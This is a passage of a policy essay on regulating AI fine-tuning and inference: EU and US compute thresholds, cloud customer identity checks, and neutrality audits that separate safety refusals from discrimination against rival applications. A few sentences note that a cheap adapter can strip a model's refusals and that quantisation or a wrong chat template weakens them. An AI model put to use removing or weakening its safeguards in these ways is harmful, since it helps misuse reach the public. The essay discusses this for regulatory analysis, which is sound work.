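6 × 37 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations,

or 0.02% of the threshold. The company would need about 5 trillion tokens to cross it.

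Cursor is an exception. On the earlier estimates, it used about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train Kimi K2.5 further, after the base model's original training had taken 5.8 × 10²⁴. That is nearly nine times the one-third threshold. The total is also more than double the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk, although Kimi K2.5 alone was below it. If those estimates are right, Cursor could face heavier duties in the EU than Moonshot did for the base model.

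With a threshold based on compute, a company can estimate its compute before it starts, and thousands of small firms can tune models without hiring lawyers. But compute is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Someone can spend a few dollars training a small adapter that removes a model's refusals, using far less compute than the threshold. A company that trains a model on trillions of tokens to teach it a new language may leave its refusals intact.

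The rule also leaves out most of what a host does. Quantising a model or using the wrong chat template can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, but the rule doesn't cover these changes because they require little or no training. A company that only hosts a model doesn't become its developer under this test, no matter how many customers it serves. It may have other duties under the Act if it sells a complete AI system for a use the Act treats as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants.

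### State laws and Chinese models in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework.

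The Act counts later tuning as part of a model's training, but it applies only to a company that has itself used, or plans to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. It therefore doesn't cover a firm that adds a small adapter to a frontier model. Nor does it cover Cursor's Composer 2, whose total of about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations is less than a quarter of the threshold. Hosting alone doesn't make a company a frontier developer. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also focuses on large developers.

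An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. It would have made a company responsible for its fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

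California's test depends on how much compute a company used to train a model, wherever the training took place. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3% of the threshold and Kimi K2.5 about 6%, so the Act doesn't apply to either model, even when an American company hosts it. Larger Chinese models may exceed the threshold, but the duties would still fall on the developer rather than the host, and California might struggle to enforce them in China.

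Members of Congress have proposed rules based on a model's origin. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. If downloading published weights counted as importing, American providers could no longer download new Chinese models. The narrower No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced that June, would keep federal agencies from using AI from China and certain other countries, but private companies could still use Chinese models through an American host. Neither bill would require anyone to test a model or monitor its use, so both address dependence on China more than the misuse of models that Americans already have.

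### Identity checks for computing customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes legally requiring the companies that supply computing to secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. The companies would check the identity of customers renting chips, much as banks check the identity of theirs.

A cloud company could do much of this without reading a customer's data. It already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can often tell large-scale training from inference by how the chips are used. It could report a very large training run to the government and leave ordinary customers alone.

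A supplier can use the size of a job to spot the training of a new frontier model, but size is a poor way to find dangerous tuning. At the rent and speed assumed earlier for Cursor's training, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $270 million, while tuning DeepSeek-V3 on a billion tokens would cost about $600. A supplier would almost certainly notice a $270 million job, but the tuning job would look like thousands of others.

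The chain of suppliers also makes the final customer hard to identify. Baseten, Fireworks and Modal lease their hardware, so a cloud company would check the identity of Fireworks but not of its customers. To find the person behind a dangerous request, Fireworks would need to check its customers, and an application company would need to check its own users. If every firm did this, a small developer might have to hand over company records before buying a few dollars' worth of tokens. Regulators could limit the burden by requiring full checks only for large purchases, tuning that removes safeguards, or access to models with dangerous abilities.

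Identity checks don't stop someone who buys a stolen key, because the provider sees the victim's name. They work better alongside spending limits and alerts for sudden changes in use, which can reveal a theft before the bill arrives.

### Neutrality duties for inference sellers

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) warns of a different abuse. A company that sells both access to a model and its own applications could weaken rival applications without changing its prices, by making them wait longer, refusing more of their requests, limiting their context or withholding new features. An AI agent that chooses tools for its users could also steer them towards the company's own services.

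The proposal would apply only to a seller that competes with its own customers and can treat them worse in ways other than price, and only if those customers depend on its service and can't easily switch. Most independent inference firms would fall outside it. Baseten and Fireworks don't usually sell rivals to their customers' applications, and a customer using a popular open model can choose another host. OpenAI is a more likely candidate, since it sells its own coding agent, Codex, as well as access to its models. The proposal doesn't cover Nvidia's supply of chips, which the Justice Department is examining.

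A seller that met the conditions would have to give similar outside customers the same quality of service as its own products, keep records of how its agents choose between tools, and offer access on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Auditors would send similar requests repeatedly, allowing for region, demand and the level of service purchased. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating a gap of more than 15% in the slowest response times or in refusal rates if it lasts for seven days without a documented reason.

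Besanson and Celani acknowledge that a company's own products may be faster for legitimate reasons, such as running in the same data centre as the model. They also expect legal difficulties in the United States, where courts are reluctant to force companies to deal with rivals. The EU's Digital Markets Act already restricts how some large platforms treat competitors. They describe how discrimination could happen but don't measure how often it does.

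### Telling a safety refusal from discrimination

Suppose a developer sells its own coding assistant and also supplies the model for a rival's. On both products, the developer's safety filter blocks 12% of requests about security flaws and 0.4% of all others. Security questions make up 5% of the assistant's traffic and 20% of the rival's, so the filter blocks about 1% of the assistant's requests and 2.7% of the rival's. The rival's refusal rate is nearly three times as high, and the rival could reasonably suspect sabotage even though the developer applies the same rule to both.

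An audit of the kind Besanson and Celani propose would compare the rival's security requests with the assistant's, and the gap would disappear. If the filter instead blocked 12% of the rival's security requests but only 6% of the assistant's, the developer would have to explain why. The auditor would have to send about 85,000 requests through each service to distinguish a refusal rate of 1% from one of 1.15% with a difference of three standard errors. It should also define the categories itself, because a developer could otherwise create a "high-risk" category that contained only its rivals.

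The developer might have a good reason to treat the rival more strictly. It knows who uses its own assistant and can close a dangerous user's account, but it may know nothing about the rival's users. If the rival verified its users' identities and sent an anonymous user code with each request, the developer could trace misuse equally well in both products and would have less reason for the stricter treatment.

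Under Heim and colleagues' approach, a supplier could legitimately refuse a customer who had failed a required identity check or used computing in a way the rules prohibited. The supplier's records would show which had happened, but not whether the supplier had applied the same check to its own products. A neutrality audit would reveal that, but it wouldn't show whether the check was effective, so a company that screened nobody would pass.

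Each approach could also create bad incentives if used alone. A duty to stop suspicious customers might lead a supplier to judge rivals suspicious more often, while a supplier required to treat everyone alike might hesitate to block a real attack if refusals could trigger an investigation. A law could protect the supplier by allowing it to block a customer immediately and requiring it to explain the block to the auditor within a few days. The supplier could tell the auditor which signal set off the filter but withhold this from the customer, since an attacker could use it to avoid the filter.

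OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's access to its models would be harder to judge because it depended on Cursor's new owner, not on any request. An auditor could not compare refusal rates if one customer got no service. The auditor could ask whether OpenAI would have cut off another company whose owner had broken a contract with it, but there may be no similar case. Under Heim and colleagues' approach, a regulator could ask whether a public rule barred SpaceX from buying access. If none did, OpenAI would have only its contract and its own distrust as reasons. Those might be enough for an ordinary supplier, but not for one with a duty to serve its rivals on fair terms.
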